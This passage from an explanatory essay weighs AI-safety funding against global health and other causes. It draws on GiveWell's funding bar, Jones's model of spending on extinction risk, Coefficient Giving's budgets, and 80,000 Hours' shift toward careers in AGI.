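GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, provides an example of falling returns. It compares programmes with a fixed benchmark. In 2026 it lowered its minimum for funding from 8 times the benchmark to 6 times because it expected to have more money, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). It estimated that the change might allow about $90 million of extra grants that year. Most of its grants remained well above the minimum, but the least productive dollar did less good than before.

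### How a spillover can reverse a ranking

When work on one cause affects another, the comparison needs a further term:

total return = direct return + spillover

The direct return is the good that the next million dollars does for the cause it funds. The spillover is the good or harm it does to the other cause. The table uses invented numbers, and in it alignment research has the higher direct return in both scenarios but the lower total.

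| Scenario | Use of the next $1 million | Direct return | Spillover | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits help safety | Alignment research | 10 | +1 | 11 |
| Audits help safety | Audits of biased software | 8 | +4 | 12 |
| Warnings distract | Alignment research | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Warnings distract | Audits of biased software | 8 | 0 | 8 |

In the first scenario, audits train inspectors and establish legal powers that regulators can later use on more dangerous models. In the second, publicity for alignment research draws attention away from people harmed by biased software. The distraction hypothesis is that this spillover is negative.

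Spillovers reverse the ranking only if they differ by more than the direct returns do. If alignment research had a direct return of 100 instead of 10, none of the spillovers in the table would change the choice, which fits Häggström's point that a diversion can be justified. Spillovers matter most to someone who thinks the two direct returns are close.

Real values for this table are hard to find. Karvonen and Marks measured a positive spillover when they used an interpretability method to reduce racial gaps in hiring decisions, but they didn't measure how much an extra dollar of interpretability research would help job applicants. The total also depends on which project gets the money. A press campaign about extinction could have a negative spillover even if interpretability research has a positive one.

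### An estimate of how much to spend on AI risk

Jones (2025) estimates an answer in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starting from the value that American agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual economic output per person.

How much to spend also depends on whether the money would work. In Jones's model, the best share of national income (GDP) to spend, s, satisfies:

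s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and δ is the probability of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

His main scenario has a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This assumes people care only about their own lives. If they also cared about one future generation as large as today's population, the best share would be 29.5%.

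Jones is uncertain about these inputs, so he ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main scenario, lowering the assumed risk from 1% to 0.1% makes it best to spend nothing. The 33.1% figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that the world should spend nothing.

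The most uncertain input is how effective the spending would be, because nobody has observed how much any amount of spending reduces extinction risk. Jones compares his result with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He accepts that the comparison is limited and that the pandemic response may not have been the right size.

Growiec and Prettner go even further in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), finding that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even if the risk is as low as sceptical AI experts believe. They call the current underinvestment in safety "colossal". But their comparison assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome. People might pay 10% of their income for a complete cure but very little for research that may fail, so this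 figure does not show how much safety research is worth funding.

One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. A field of a few thousand people could not use that much well next year, even if it could grow enough to do so over a decade. Jones's result also compares spending on safety with ordinary consumption, not with other good causes. He notes that the same method could apply to other existential risks. If it showed that pandemic preparedness also deserved more money, governments could fund both through taxes that reduce ordinary consumption, without cutting spending on malaria.

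Jones ends by asking what policies should address the "huge externalities" of AI companies, and whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to fund safety research. Such a tax would raise money and slow development a little. But a careful company would pay as much per chip as a careless one, so the tax would not reward safety directly.

### How one funder divides its money

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has to make these comparisons because it funds AI safety, global health and farm animal welfare. Its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million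 in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

Funding for other causes has grown too. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that the foundation approved more than $400 million for global health and farm animals in 2025. In 2026 the foundation raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion and set up a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope with cuts in health aid. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has left the foundation's other work short of money, though AI's share of the total may well be rising.

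Global health might have received even more funding if AI safety had not grown. The chief executive acknowledges in the letter that the foundation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between areas.

Part of the growth depends on AI itself. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes a one-off surge in giving from Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, in the expectation that other donors will soon arrive. The chief executive's letter links the expected donations to the AI boom. The foundation admits that the forecast depends on the price of very volatile assets, how much of that wealth goes to charity, and how much of those donations goes to global health. If AI companies lost most of their value, health programmes that had expanded in anticipation might be among the first to suffer.

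The foundation has also created a small financial link between the causes. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it will normally give the shares from its charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation. If one of those companies succeeds, money originally spent on AI safety will also help pay for bed nets.

Money may not be the scarcest resource. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* identifies staff time as the main limit on growth. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that when the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Spending some of that money on malaria nets might then delay little safety work, but hiring a talented health researcher to assess AI grants could harm global health more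 than a budget cut would.

The chief executive's letter also gives a reason not to apply the rule of equal marginal returns too mechanically. Returns can rise before they fall. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student side project to train people for AI safety careers. The first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder looking only at what the first few dollars achieved might have stopped there. But the chief executive chose this example because it succeeded, and it does not show how many similar side projects failed.

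### A career adviser turns to AI

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, has narrowed its work more sharply. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in 2025 it said it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Its announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), gives three reasons: AGI might arrive within a decade, there was still time to influence it before laws and norms settled, and the organisation lacked the staff to cover AI properly along with everything else.

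In its announcement, 80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers outside AI, and it openly accepted that other areas would be more neglected as a result. For those areas, this is a real case of displacement. The organisation explains that listing a job outside AI takes almost nothing away from listing AI jobs, but writing an article about such a job takes up a writer who could otherwise write about AI.

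How much other causes lose depends on who fills the gap. 80,000 Hours pointed to organisations such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, invited others to start new ones, and kept its old articles online. It also said not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. An experienced epidemiologist, for example, might achieve much more by staying in public health than by starting over in machine learning. But students who haven't chosen a field are the most likely to follow a career adviser, and they may never look at an old article on global health.

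Critics within effective altruism did not necessarily reject the decision. *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a forum post by a newcomer, accepts that the change may be justified but objects to a lack of transparency and consultation. Another forum member, untanglerfish, asked the organisation to commit in advance to returning to a wider range of causes if AI progress failed to meet stated targets. The commenter feared that AI safety might otherwise take over the movement irreversibly.

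That request became more relevant as the forecast changed. The original announcement referred to AGI by 2030. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" because it now considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. The case for AI work might still hold if AGI arrives a few years later, but people who start training now in vaccine research or energy policy would also have more time to achieve something first.
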